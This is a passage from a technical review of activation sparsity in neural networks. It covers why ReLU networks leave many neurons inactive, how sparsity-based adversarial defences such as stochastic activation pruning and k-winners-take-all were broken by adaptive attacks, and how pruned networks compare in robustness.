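where the angle brackets denote the dot product. Before training, the outgoing weights are random, average zero and have nothing to do with the target. Averaged over these random weights, every term vanishes except the one where j = i, which leaves pᵢ times the average squared length of vᵢ. This is positive, so gradient descent tends to lower pᵢ. Intuitively, an untrained neuron adds a random vector to the prediction, and a smaller random vector does less damage. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy.

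The push is proportional to pᵢ, so small steps shrink the pre-activation towards zero without making it negative. But an update for one input can switch the neuron off for another. For example, a neuron with incoming weights (1, −1.2) has a pre-activation of 1 on the input (1, 0) and 0.08 on the input (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting 0.2 times the first input from the weights lowers these values to 0.8 and −0.08, so the neuron no longer fires on the second input.

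The proof covers only the last layer, and only the first training step, because after one update the outgoing weights depend on the targets. In T5, the share of active neurons kept falling for many more steps and then stayed low.

### Fewer active neurons with SAM

SAM gives a more direct link to flatness. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, study a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single output f. If neuron j has output hⱼ and outgoing weight aⱼ, the squared length of the output's weight gradient is

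‖∇f‖² = sum over active neurons of (hⱼ² + aⱼ²‖x‖²).

Inactive neurons add nothing to this sum. SAM's approximate penalty on the weight gradient is ρ|r|‖∇f‖ here, where r is the error in the output. With learning rate η, the penalty contributes a term to each update that lowers every active pre-activation by

ηρ|r| hⱼ‖x‖² / ‖∇f‖.

As in Li and colleagues' result, the push is proportional to the neuron's output. It acts throughout training but weakens as the error shrinks, and the ordinary gradient can outweigh it for neurons the network needs.

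But flatness does not always favour fewer active neurons. Suppose the input and the target are both 1. One neuron with both weights equal to 1 fits the example perfectly, and so do a hundred neurons with all their weights equal to 0.1. ‖∇f‖² is 2 for both networks, so they are equally flat by the Hessian trace. Flatness does favour switching off neurons that cancel each other out. Two neurons with incoming weights of 1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1 add nothing to the output but add 4 to ‖∇f‖².

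Andriushchenko and colleagues tested SAM on a network with 100 hidden neurons trained to imitate a network with three. With ρ = 0.6, only 10 of the 100 neurons fired on at least one training example. The weights grew with ρ, so SAM was not simply shrinking them to zero, as a weight penalty would.

They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In its last block, the share of active neurons fell from 100% with ordinary training to 77% with SAM at ρ = 0.6, a radius 12 times the default. In a vision transformer with GELU neurons, SAM did not reduce the number of active neurons.

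These experiments show that SAM can reduce the number of neurons a ReLU network uses. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted a neuron as active if it fired on any training example, and in the ResNet its activation also had to reach at least 5% of the largest one. Li and colleagues instead measured the share of neurons that fire on each input. The drop from 100% to 77% means 23% of the neurons were nearly or completely inactive on the whole training set. The remaining neurons could each fire on more inputs than before, so the drop doesn't establish that SAM makes the network sparser on a typical input.

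### Noise from large learning rates

Most networks are trained without SAM, so a general explanation must come from ordinary training. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) propose noise in stochastic gradient descent as the explanation. With a large learning rate, the training loss can level off until the experimenter lowers the rate. During this phase, the random choice of examples keeps disturbing the weights.

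Their clearest case is a diagonal linear network, which computes the sum of uᵢvᵢxᵢ over the input features. The gradient for uᵢ contains vᵢ as a factor, and the gradient for vᵢ contains uᵢ, so the noise in each weight is proportional to the other weight. Multiplicative noise like this tends to shrink a quantity. If a number is randomly multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5 at each step, with equal probability, its expected value stays the same, but ten multiplications by each factor reduce it to about 6% of its starting value. Fitting the data keeps the weights on useful features from shrinking, while the weights on the other features decay to zero.

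Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2022) had earlier proved a result of this kind for diagonal networks, under assumptions that make it possible to recover a sparse solution. For general networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues only conjecture that the noise reduces the gradients of the output with respect to the weights. In ReLU networks, training could reduce these gradients by making each neuron fire on fewer examples.

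The noise appears to be essential. In diagonal networks, full-batch gradient descent did not generally find the sparsest solution, even with a large learning rate. The 2/η limit on curvature applies to full-batch gradient descent too, so it is not enough to explain the sparsity.

In DenseNet-100, a convolutional network, a measure of active features near the output was typically 50–60% after training with small learning rates and 10–20% with larger ones. The measure counts neurons as one if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.95. If all ten neurons in a layer are active on the same half of the inputs, 50% are active on average, but the measure gives 5%. The lower values at larger learning rates could therefore partly reflect neurons becoming copies of each other instead of becoming inactive.

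Noisy labels can have a similar effect. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports sparse activation patterns in experiments ranging from a single neuron with random label errors to a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing.

### Noise added to the inputs

Noise in the inputs is another reason neurons stay inactive. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to reconstruct clean images from copies with added Gaussian noise. A strongly active ReLU neuron passes on all the noise in its pre-activation, while one far below zero blocks nearly all of it. A neuron whose noise-free pre-activation is two standard deviations of the noise below zero passes on only about 0.6% as much squared error as a strongly active one. Training therefore keeps a neuron's pre-activation well below zero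 unless its signal reduces the reconstruction error by more than its noise increases it.

*Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) found that noise in the inputs and hidden layers makes activations sparser. Bricken and colleagues later corrected some of its equations and tested more kinds of networks. In a small version of GPT-2 with three MLP blocks, they added noise before each block during the first part of training. The share of active neurons fell from 17% to 6% in the first block, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. The network stayed sparse after they removed the noise, with no significant loss of performance.

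For very small noise, training on noisy inputs amounts to penalizing the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Bricken and colleagues report that this penalty alone did not produce sparse activations, so low sensitivity to tiny input changes is not enough to make a network sparse. Larger noise matters because it can push a neuron across the ReLU threshold. Bricken and colleagues don't claim that their networks resist adversarial attacks, since both noise and sparsity can cause gradient masking.

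Noise did not always work as intended. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, became sparser mainly because some neurons died, and its validation accuracy fell from 82% to about 62%. In one setting, SGD with a low learning rate and large batches left about half the neurons active despite the noise.

Standard training does not include this added noise, but a network can be sparse without it. The small GPT-2 had at most 30% of its neurons active in each block without the noise. However, a classifier with one hidden layer had 66% active, so standard training doesn't make every network sparse.

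### What the proofs cover

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, compare these four explanations and argue that each depends on conditions that ordinary deep networks don't meet. This is their comparison in outline:

| Explanation | Depth of network | Training steps | Special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random outgoing weights | Last layer only | First step | None |
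| SAM | Two layers | All | SAM |
| Large learning rates | Two layers, diagonal | All | None |
| Noisy inputs | Deep | All | Added Gaussian noise |

The entry for noisy inputs overstates the support for that explanation, because Bricken and colleagues derive their result for one hidden layer and support it in deeper networks only by experiment. Peng and colleagues propose flatness as a more general explanation because SGD tends to find flat minima in deep networks without special training. The hundred-neuron example shows that a small Hessian trace is not enough for this explanation to hold.

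### Language models with smooth activations

The T5 figures don't carry over directly to the language models of 2025 and 2026, because most of them use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. These functions give small negative outputs where a ReLU would output exactly zero, so almost every neuron is active by the strict definition.

Researchers can count small outputs as zero, but the measured sparsity then depends on the cutoff. At a pre-activation of −3, GELU outputs about −0.004 and SiLU about −0.14. With a cutoff of 0.01 in absolute value, the GELU neuron counts as inactive and the SiLU neuron as active. A sparsity percentage for such a model therefore means little unless the activation function and cutoff are reported with it.

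The tendency behind sparsity can persist with smooth activation functions. Li and colleagues trained the language model BERT with several activation functions and found that most pre-activations became negative with GELU, much as with ReLU. With tanh, which levels off at −1 instead of zero, the network did not become sparse. Mirzadeh and colleagues, cited by Peng and colleagues, proposed returning to ReLU in language models so that hardware can skip the neurons that output exactly zero.

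## Defences that force activations to be sparse

Ordinary training already leaves many neurons inactive on each input. Two defences from 2018 and 2019 forced more of them to output zero, in the hope of making networks harder to fool. Both papers reported large gains in robust accuracy, but both defences were vulnerable to attacks other researchers designed for them. There is a sound mathematical reason why inactive neurons might help, but it applies only until an attack activates them.

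### Why inactive neurons might help

A slight change to the input leaves an inactive ReLU neuron's output at zero, so only the active neurons pass the change on, each according to its own row of the weight matrix. As long as the set of active neurons stays the same, the layer's Lipschitz constant can be calculated from their rows alone. Leaving out the inactive neurons' rows never raises this constant and often lowers it.

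Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron A has the weight row (1, 0) and is active. Neuron B has the weight row (0, 2) and is inactive because its pre-activation is −0.1. The Lipschitz constant is 2 with both rows but 1 with A's row alone.

The lower constant holds only over a short distance. Moving the input along B's row raises B's pre-activation by 2 per unit of distance, so B switches on after 0.1/2 = 0.05, a tenth of the common L2 budget of 0.5. A perturbation of the full 0.5 in this direction raises B's output from 0 to 0.9. The same change along A's row raises A's output by only 0.5, so the inactive neuron is the better target for an attacker.

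An inactive neuron's distance from switching on is the size of its negative pre-activation divided by the norm of its weight row. The percentage of inactive neurons doesn't measure this distance, so a layer with 95% of its neurons just below zero may be easier to attack than one with 50% far below. The weights of the active neurons also matter, because one active neuron with a row of norm 10 can amplify an input change ten times as much as 100 active neurons with mutually perpendicular rows of norm 1.

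### A certificate that leaves out inactive neurons

Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, turn this argument into a proof of robustness for individual inputs. They choose a set of inactive neurons to ignore and prove that the predicted label cannot change if the L2 length of the attack is at most the smaller of

r and m / (2‖A‖ℓ).

Here r is the distance within which none of the ignored neurons can switch on, and m is the margin, the predicted class's lead over the runner-up. ‖A‖ is the Lipschitz constant of the last layer, and ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers without the ignored neurons.

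Ignoring more neurons lowers ℓ but can also lower r. Suppose the two-neuron layer feeds into a last layer with ‖A‖ = 1. The certified radius then depends on whether the proof ignores neuron B:

| Margin | Radius if the proof ignores B | Radius if the proof includes B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Ignoring B doubles the radius with the small margin, but including B gives a larger radius with the large margin, because a proof that ignores B can't cover attacks longer than 0.05.

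A deep network has too many possible choices to check them all, so Muthukumar and Sulam search over the radius instead. For each candidate radius, they work through the layers, ignore every neuron that cannot switch on within that radius, and check whether the margin is large enough. If it is, they try a larger radius.

They tested the method on fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 500 neurons, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In typical settings, leaving out inactive neurons made the Lipschitz constant two to three times smaller. The certificates were much faster to compute than with two existing methods, FastLip and RecurJac. RecurJac certified the most images in ordinarily trained networks. When training also pushed the rows of the weight matrices towards being perpendicular, the new method did best on MNIST and was among the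 best on SVHN.

These experiments compare ways of proving robustness for the same networks, so they don't test whether making a network sparser makes it more robust. Muthukumar and Sulam also estimated how sensitive the outputs of networks with one hidden layer are to changes in the weights when the inputs are attacked. Leaving out inactive neurons lowered their estimate for moderate attacks, especially in wide networks, but made no difference once the attacks were large enough.

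### Stochastic activation pruning

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed stochastic activation pruning (SAP), a defence that can be applied to a trained network without extra training. Each time the network runs, SAP samples neurons from each layer with replacement, giving each a probability proportional to the size of its activation. It sets the activations of neurons that were never drawn to zero and scales up the rest so that each activation keeps the same average value.

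For a layer with activations of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and four draws, the numbers are:

| Activation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in each draw | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of surviving | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Value if it survives | 5.33 | 3.95 | 2.91 | 2.91 |

The large activations change little from run to run, but the small ones jump between 0 and 2.91. Dhillon and colleagues saw this randomness as part of the defence. They treated the network and its attacker as players in a game, and in game theory a player whose opponent knows their strategy often does best to choose moves at random.

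They applied SAP to a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, drawing as many samples in each layer as the layer has activations. The L-infinity attack took steps of one brightness level, so a budget of 4/255 allowed only four steps. They computed the attack once on the SAP network, averaging each gradient over ten random runs, and once on the original network without SAP. The table gives accuracy in percent.

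| Budget | Original network | SAP, attack computed on SAP | SAP, attack computed on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 1/255 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2/255 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 4/255 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

The claimed gain at 4/255 was from 31.0% to 76.7%. But the last column shows that SAP's robust accuracy at 4/255 was at most 50.8%, because an attacker who knows everything about the SAP network can also use adversarial examples made on the original network. An attack designed for the defended network should not do worse than one borrowed from another network. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to noisier gradients in the attack on SAP, which is a form of gradient masking.

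The attack was probably weak even against the original network, which kept 50.1% accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255. Ten steps of PGD at the same size reduced the accuracy of Wei and colleagues' ordinarily trained PreActResNet-18 to 8.9%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, explain that this work undermined defences with random layers, including stochastic activation pruning (SAP), because an attacker can average the gradient over many runs, which cancels much of the noise and leaves a usable direction.

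Dhillon and colleagues had averaged gradients too, but over too few runs for the results to converge. Averaging over ten runs reduces random noise only about threefold. When they used more runs in a one-step attack, SAP's accuracy fell further. They stopped at 1,000 runs, which took about six hours for 512 images on eight GPUs. SAP's robustness in this first evaluation therefore partly reflected how much computation the attack needed, and a more efficient attack could do better.

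Dhillon and colleagues' other experiments give little reason to credit sparsity. Permanently deleting the smallest weights, with no randomness, did not improve robustness. They explain that an attacker can compute the gradient of the pruned network and that the attack still passes through the remaining weights. Random weight pruning, dropout (which deletes activations at random regardless of size) and several kinds of Gaussian noise did not help noticeably either. They left open why SAP alone seemed to work.

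### k-winners-take-all

Xiao and colleagues removed the randomness and replaced the ReLU with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. They set k to a fixed fraction γ of each layer's size, usually 0.1 or 0.2. Li and colleagues' Top-128 transformer used the same kind of rule.

k-WTA makes the output jump. Suppose two neurons have values of 1.01 and 1.00, the layer keeps only the larger, and the next layer multiplies them by 4 and −4. The output is 4.04. If a tiny input change lowers the first value to 0.99, the second neuron wins and the output becomes −4.00. With ReLUs, both neurons would stay active and the output would move only from 0.04 to −0.04, a change about a hundred times smaller.

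The argument for inactive neurons therefore fails for k-WTA. A ReLU neuron switches on at an output of zero, so its effect grows gradually as the input changes. A k-WTA neuron can jump from zero to its full activation, and at that point the network has no finite Lipschitz constant. As a result, a k-WTA layer can be far less stable than an ordinary one even though it is very sparse.

Xiao and colleagues introduced the jumps on purpose. They asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated", meaning that they still exist but are hard for an attacker to find. They prove that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even a small change in the input's direction almost certainly changes which neurons win. The gradient at one point then describes only a tiny region around it, and PGD soon steps outside that region. They argue that training still works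 because a small change to the weights affects the winners for only a few training examples at a time.

The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The next table gives the results for γ = 0.1, in percent. C&W and DeepFool search for the smallest change that alters the label, and MIM is PGD with momentum. The transfer attack uses adversarial examples made on a separate VGG-19 network.

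| | Ordinary training, ReLU | Ordinary training, k-WTA | Adversarial training, ReLU | Adversarial training, k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.9 | 89.3 | 83.5 | 78.9 |
| PGD | 0.0 | 13.3 | 46.3 | 51.4 |
| C&W | 0.0 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 64.4 |
| DeepFool | 1.5 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 70.4 |
| MIM | 0.0 | 13.1 | 45.9 | 50.7 |
| Transfer | 18.9 | 62.6 | 71.0 | 73.4 |

Under the most effective attack in each column, robust accuracy rose from 0.0% to 13.1% with ordinary training and from 43.6% to 50.7% with adversarial training. On SVHN, with a larger budget, the adversarially trained network improved from 42.7% to 56.9%.

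The differences between attacks suggest that several of them failed to find adversarial examples that existed for the k-WTA network. On the adversarially trained ReLU network, the first four attacks gave accuracies within about three points of each other. On its k-WTA counterpart, the accuracies ranged from 50.7% to 70.4%. C&W was the strongest attack on the ReLU network, but on the k-WTA network it left accuracy 13 points higher than PGD did. If k-WTA had mainly removed adversarial examples, the accuracies would probably have stayed closer together.

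Xiao and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found that, unlike with SAP, transferred examples did not fool the network more often than attacks using its own gradients. But passing such checks doesn't prove that a network is free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that researchers can miss gradient masking even when they check for the five signs commonly used to detect it.

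Xiao and colleagues also expected k-WTA to resist attacks that replace a discontinuous step with a smooth one when computing gradients. They knew of no good smooth substitute, and they argued that the errors from any substitute would build up from layer to layer. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around the defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of attacks that don't use the network's gradients, reports that they ran PGD for 400 steps and used averaging to estimate the gradient better. Averaging can recover the overall slope of a jagged function, which the gradient at a single point reflects poorly.

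Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, including k-WTA, and reduced their accuracy substantially below what was first claimed. Nearly all the original papers had tested their defences against some kind of adaptive attack, but often they reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Xiao and colleagues tested k-WTA mainly with standard gradient-based attacks, even though k-WTA was designed to make those gradients useless.

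### Sparsity with adversarial training held fixed

A fair test of sparsity would compare two networks given the same adversarial training, with only one forced to be sparse. Both older papers include such a comparison, but neither settles whether sparsity improves robustness.

Dhillon and colleagues added SAP to a ResNet-20 that they had trained on 80% clean and 20% attacked images, with an attack budget of 2/255. SAP made little difference to accuracy at small budgets and raised it by about eight points at 16/255 and 32/255. The attack took one step and again had to estimate gradients from random runs, so SAP may simply have weakened it. They also tried SAP on game-playing agents without adversarial training. On six Atari games, SAP lowered scores by 4.5% to 65.8% when there was no attack, and raised them in nearly all the tests with an attack.

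Adversarial training makes it harder to interpret comparisons between k-WTA and ReLU networks. If PGD cannot find strong attacks on a k-WTA network during training, the network never learns to resist them, even though it nominally receives the same training as the ReLU network. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, and they list k-WTA as an example. The seven-point gain in Xiao and colleagues' results is therefore not good evidence for sparsity.

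In Xiao and colleagues' tests of k-WTA, more sparsity improved robustness only up to a point. Lowering γ from 0.2 to about 0.1 raised accuracy under PGD with little effect on clean accuracy, but below about 0.1 both accuracies fell sharply. Since a smaller γ also makes the jumps larger, the initial rise could come from stronger gradient masking.

*MeanSparse* (2024) allows a better test of sparsity's effect than earlier proposals because it sparsifies a network's features after adversarial training, so the same trained weights can be compared with and without sparsity. The paper reports that this improves robustness whichever activation function the network uses. The method sets small deviations of each feature from its mean to zero. The feature itself can stay well above zero, so this differs from having few active neurons. Removing small deviations might block small attacks, but it also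 removes the gradient wherever the deviation is set to zero. The gain can be credited to sparsity only if it survives an adaptive attack that gets past these flat regions.

*MeanSparse* also cites work on smooth adversarial training, which found that replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation can make adversarially trained networks more robust. So a change that makes a network less sparse by the strict definition can also make it more robust. Tramèr and colleagues don't rule out that some versions of the defences they broke could help, but they say such a claim needs a strong adaptive evaluation. Neither SAP nor k-WTA has passed one, and it remains unproven that forcing sparsity adds any benefit beyond adversarial training.

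## Pruned networks, robustness and flatness

Unlike SAP and k-WTA, pruning leaves a fixed network with ordinary gradients, so standard attacks measure its robustness more accurately. But the results of pruning studies can depend on which unpruned network they use for comparison.

### How pruning works

Magnitude pruning takes a trained dense network, meaning one with all its weights, and sets the weights with the smallest magnitude to zero. It then trains the remaining weights a little longer to recover lost accuracy. The weights can be removed all at once or in rounds, with retraining after each round. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights and usually loses less accuracy at the same sparsity than structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or filters and so makes the network faster on ordinary hardware.

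A weight's size is only a rough guide to its importance. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually about 10, and a weight of 0.5 on an input that is usually about 0.1. Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight, which contributes 1 to the pre-activation, and keeps the second, which contributes 0.05. If an attacker shifts both inputs by the same amount, the remaining weight passes on five times as much of the shift as the deleted one would. Robustness-aware pruning tries to avoid this by choosing which weights to keep based on their effect on the adversarial loss.

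Sparse training keeps the network sparse throughout its main training run. Some versions fix the set of non-zero weights from the start, while others regularly delete some weights and restore others.

Researchers can compare a sparse network with a dense one of the same architecture, a smaller dense one with the same number of weights, or one with equal clean accuracy. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity was at best 0.6 points more robust than the full dense network, but 2.7 points more robust than a dense network with the same number of weights. The 0.6-point gain is the relevant one for whether sparsity itself improves robustness, while the 2.7-point gain shows how best to use a limited number of weights.

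### Moderate and heavy pruning

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, argued that moderate pruning makes networks more robust and heavy pruning makes them less robust. They began with linear classifiers, where the effect depends on the type of attack. An L-infinity attack of size ε can lower the correct class's lead by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while an L2 attack of the same size can lower it by ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

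A hundred weights of 0.1 have an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of 10, whereas a single weight of 1 has an L2 norm and an L1 norm of 1. If classifiers with these weights classify an input correctly by the same margin, the sparse one withstands an L-infinity attack ten times as large but is no more robust to L2 attacks. Consistent with this, in the experiments on handwritten digits, pruning made linear classifiers more robust to L-infinity attacks, but their robustness to L2 attacks stayed level or fell slightly.

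Guo and colleagues prove that randomly deleting weights from a deep ReLU network lowers an upper bound on its expected local Lipschitz constant. The bound has the form c(1 − η), where c depends on the original weights and η grows with sparsity. But according to the proof outline, η comes from the chance that every neuron in the last hidden layer is inactive, in which case the network no longer responds to its input. If each of 100 neurons had an independent 50% chance of being inactive, the chance of all being inactive would be about 10⁻³⁰. The theorem therefore guarantees almost no improvement for a network that still works. It also assumes random deletion, while the experiments used magnitude pruning.

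The experiments are better evidence. The team trained two small networks on MNIST and two deeper ones on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. They repeatedly deleted a third of the remaining weights and retrained. Robustness to both L-infinity and L2 attacks rose with sparsity up to a threshold, then fell. Penalizing activations produced a similar pattern. In one MNIST network, accuracy under a one-step attack was 28.6% when 45% of the neurons feeding the last layer were inactive, 39.9% when 76% were, and 21.0% when 95% were.

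They also tested two very sparse MNIST networks from an earlier pruning paper that Guo had co-written:

| | LeNet-300-100, dense | LeNet-300-100, 98.2% sparse | LeNet-5, dense | LeNet-5, 99.1% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under a one-step L-infinity attack of 0.1 | 26.6% | 38.2% | 78.9% | 67.9% |
| Average L2 distance to an adversarial example | 1.39 | 1.11 | 2.72 | 1.74 |

Pruning made LeNet-300-100 more robust by one measure and less robust by the other, so testing with a single attack could have been misleading. In the main experiments, robustness, especially to L2 attacks, sometimes fell sharply before clean accuracy did, so a network pruned until its clean accuracy dropped could already have become much easier to fool.

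It is unclear whether the reported gains would hold under current evaluation standards. The L-infinity tests used only one-step attacks, with or without a random start, which are much weaker than many-step PGD. The pruned networks were also trained for longer because of the retraining rounds, so a dense network trained equally long would have been a better control. Guo and colleagues note that two other groups studying pruning at about the same time had reached opposite conclusions.

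### Sparse adversarial training

Chen and colleagues asked whether sparsity could reduce robust overfitting, the fall in test robustness late in adversarial training. They developed two main methods.

Robust Bird finds a fixed set of weights to keep. It briefly trains a dense network on clean images and records, after each epoch, which weights magnitude pruning would delete. Once the set of weights to delete has nearly stopped changing, the method deletes them, resets the rest to their initial values and begins adversarial training. This takes far less computation than finding the set by adversarially training the dense network first.

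Flying Bird starts adversarial training with a random set of connections and changes the set every 2,000 updates. It deletes the smallest weights, then restores an equal number of missing connections where the loss has the largest gradient. A variant, Flying Bird+, can also change the overall sparsity. It deletes more weights when the gap between training and test robustness keeps growing and restores more when the validation loss stops improving.

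The next table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. All the smaller networks have a nominal sparsity of 80% or the equivalent number of weights, though Flying Bird+ ends up sparser than that and needs half as much computation per image as Flying Bird. "Best" is the robust accuracy at the training checkpoint chosen on validation images, and "gap" is the difference between training and test robustness.

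| Network | PGD, best | PGD, final | Gap | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.1 | 43.6 | 38.8 | 47.4 | 41.6 |
| Smaller dense | 49.0 | 44.2 | 21.7 | – | – |
| Random pruning | 49.3 | 44.0 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Robust Bird | 50.2 | 46.1 | 23.4 | 45.9 | 42.5 |
| Flying Bird | 51.6 | 46.4 | 28.9 | 47.6 | 43.6 |
| Flying Bird+ | 51.7 | 47.5 | 23.9 | 47.1 | 44.1 |

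Sparsity clearly reduced robust overfitting. At the end of training, Flying Bird+ was 2.5 points more robust than the dense network under AutoAttack. But its best result was 0.3 points below the dense network's best, and Flying Bird's was only 0.1 points above it. A dense network with early stopping reached 47.4%, well above any of the sparse networks at the end of training. As with adversarial weight perturbation, most of the benefit comes from preventing a decline that early stopping also prevents.

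The smaller dense network had the narrowest gap in the table, but its best robust accuracy was among the lowest. A narrow gap can mean that a network has too few weights to fit its attacked training images. By adding each network's gap to its final test accuracy, we can estimate that the full dense network classified about 82% of attacked training images correctly, Flying Bird+ about 71% and the smaller dense network about 66%. Flying Bird+ was still more robust on test images than the smaller dense network, so the arrangement of the remaining weights matters as well as their number.

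The benefit varied between datasets and architectures. On CIFAR-100, Flying Bird+ raised ResNet-18's final PGD accuracy from 19.6% to 23.4%, while its best accuracy fell from 26.9% to 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, with the larger WideResNet-34-10 at 80% sparsity, the gap narrowed from 52.6 to 46.7 points, but final robust accuracy stayed at 46.8%. Best accuracy rose from 54.7% to 55.3%, so the drop from best to final accuracy grew slightly.

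Chen and colleagues have a strong case that Flying Bird+ reduces computation. At the nominal 80% sparsity, it needed about 84% fewer arithmetic operations than the dense ResNet-18, both in training and in use. Ordinary hardware can exploit only part of this reduction, because the remaining weights are scattered throughout the network.

### Whether the sparse networks are flatter

Chen and colleagues connect these results to flatness, so their claim covers sparsity, robustness and flatness. They plotted the loss around the final weights of ResNet-18 and found wider, flatter valleys for Flying Bird and Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity than for the dense network. The valley for Flying Bird+ also looked flatter than that for a randomly pruned network, so having fewer weights probably doesn't fully explain the flatness. In another set of plots, Robust Bird gave adversarial training a flatter starting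 point, but at 30% sparsity rather than the 80% or 90% used in the main experiments.

The plots are weak evidence because they show the loss in only a few directions and do not give a sharpness value to compare with robustness across many networks. Sharpness is also hard to compare between networks with different numbers of weights, because reasonable measures can disagree. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 weights, with no interactions between them. Deleting 900 weights reduces the Hessian trace from 1,000 to 100, so the pruned network is ten times flatter by that measure, even if the loss is as sensitive to each remaining weight as before. However, a random weight change of fixed length would raise the loss equally in both networks, so the pruned network is no flatter by that measure.

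Even an accurate measurement would not show that flatness narrowed the gap, because limited capacity could produce both a flatter loss and a smaller gap. Sparse networks fit their attacked training images less closely, and Kim and colleagues found that the adversarial loss on training images predicted the gap far better than sharpness did. Separating the two explanations would require comparing sparse networks that fit the training images equally well but differ in flatness.

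### Robustness-aware pruning under a common test

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, had a more modest aim than improving on the dense network: to lose as little robustness as possible when deleting weights. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a dense network adversarially.
2. Give every weight an importance score and adjust the scores by gradient descent to lower the adversarial loss of the pruned network.
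3. Delete the weights with the lowest scores and train the rest adversarially.

In the earlier example of a neuron with two weights, this procedure could keep the smaller weight if deleting it would raise the adversarial loss more than deleting the larger one would. Chen and colleagues point out that the original CIFAR-10 experiments also used 500,000 extra images with machine-generated labels, so the published figures aren't directly comparable with those of methods that used only the standard training set.

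Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, addressed such differences by retesting published methods under the same conditions. They identified 26 methods for pruning networks while preserving robustness and found that only nine of the original papers had used AutoAttack. They then pruned networks with the 11 implementations they could run, trained HYDRA without the extra images, and attacked the resulting networks with AutoAttack at 8/255.

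The table gives robust accuracy for unstructured pruning of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. HARP learns importance scores and chooses how many weights to delete in each layer. PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network to imitate the robust dense one. LAMP adjusts magnitude pruning so that sparsity can differ between layers, and it takes little compute.

| Method | Dense starting network | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
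|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| PwoA | 49.5 | 45.4 | 41.3 | 29.0 |
| HYDRA | 46.9 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| Flying Bird | – | 46.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| Robust Bird | – | 43.4 | 44.6 | 37.1 |
| Magnitude, same sparsity in every layer | – | 39.7 | 37.6 | 30.0 |
| Magnitude with LAMP | – | 42.2 | 39.9 | 37.0 |

Robustness-aware pruning beat plain magnitude pruning, but much of its advantage disappeared when magnitude pruning could vary the sparsity between layers. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA led uniform magnitude pruning by 8.8 points and LAMP, which varies the sparsity, by 1.8. Piras and colleagues suggest that HARP and Flying Bird do well because they also choose a suitable sparsity for each layer. If every layer loses 99% of its weights, a layer that was already small can become a bottleneck.

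These results do not show that pruning improves on a robust dense network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all five methods that started from a robust dense network lost robust accuracy at every sparsity tested. HYDRA gained one point on VGG-16 at 90% sparsity, and some networks gained robustness on SVHN. But Piras and colleagues had trouble training with several methods on SVHN and based their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10. They gave no dense comparisons for Flying Bird or Robust Bird, which do not start from a fully trained robust network.

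At 90% sparsity, pruning with HARP raised clean accuracy from 81.3% to 83.4%, while robust accuracy fell by about four points. Judged only on clean images, the pruned network would have seemed better than the original.

The retest also gave lower figures than many of the original papers. Flying Bird's robust accuracy at 90% sparsity was 46.5%, compared with a published 51.0% under PGD, and other methods scored up to 6.4 points below their published figures. These differences do not mean that pruning causes gradient masking, because Chen and colleagues' dense ResNet-18 also lost 3.7 points when they replaced PGD with AutoAttack, while Flying Bird at 80% sparsity lost 4.1.

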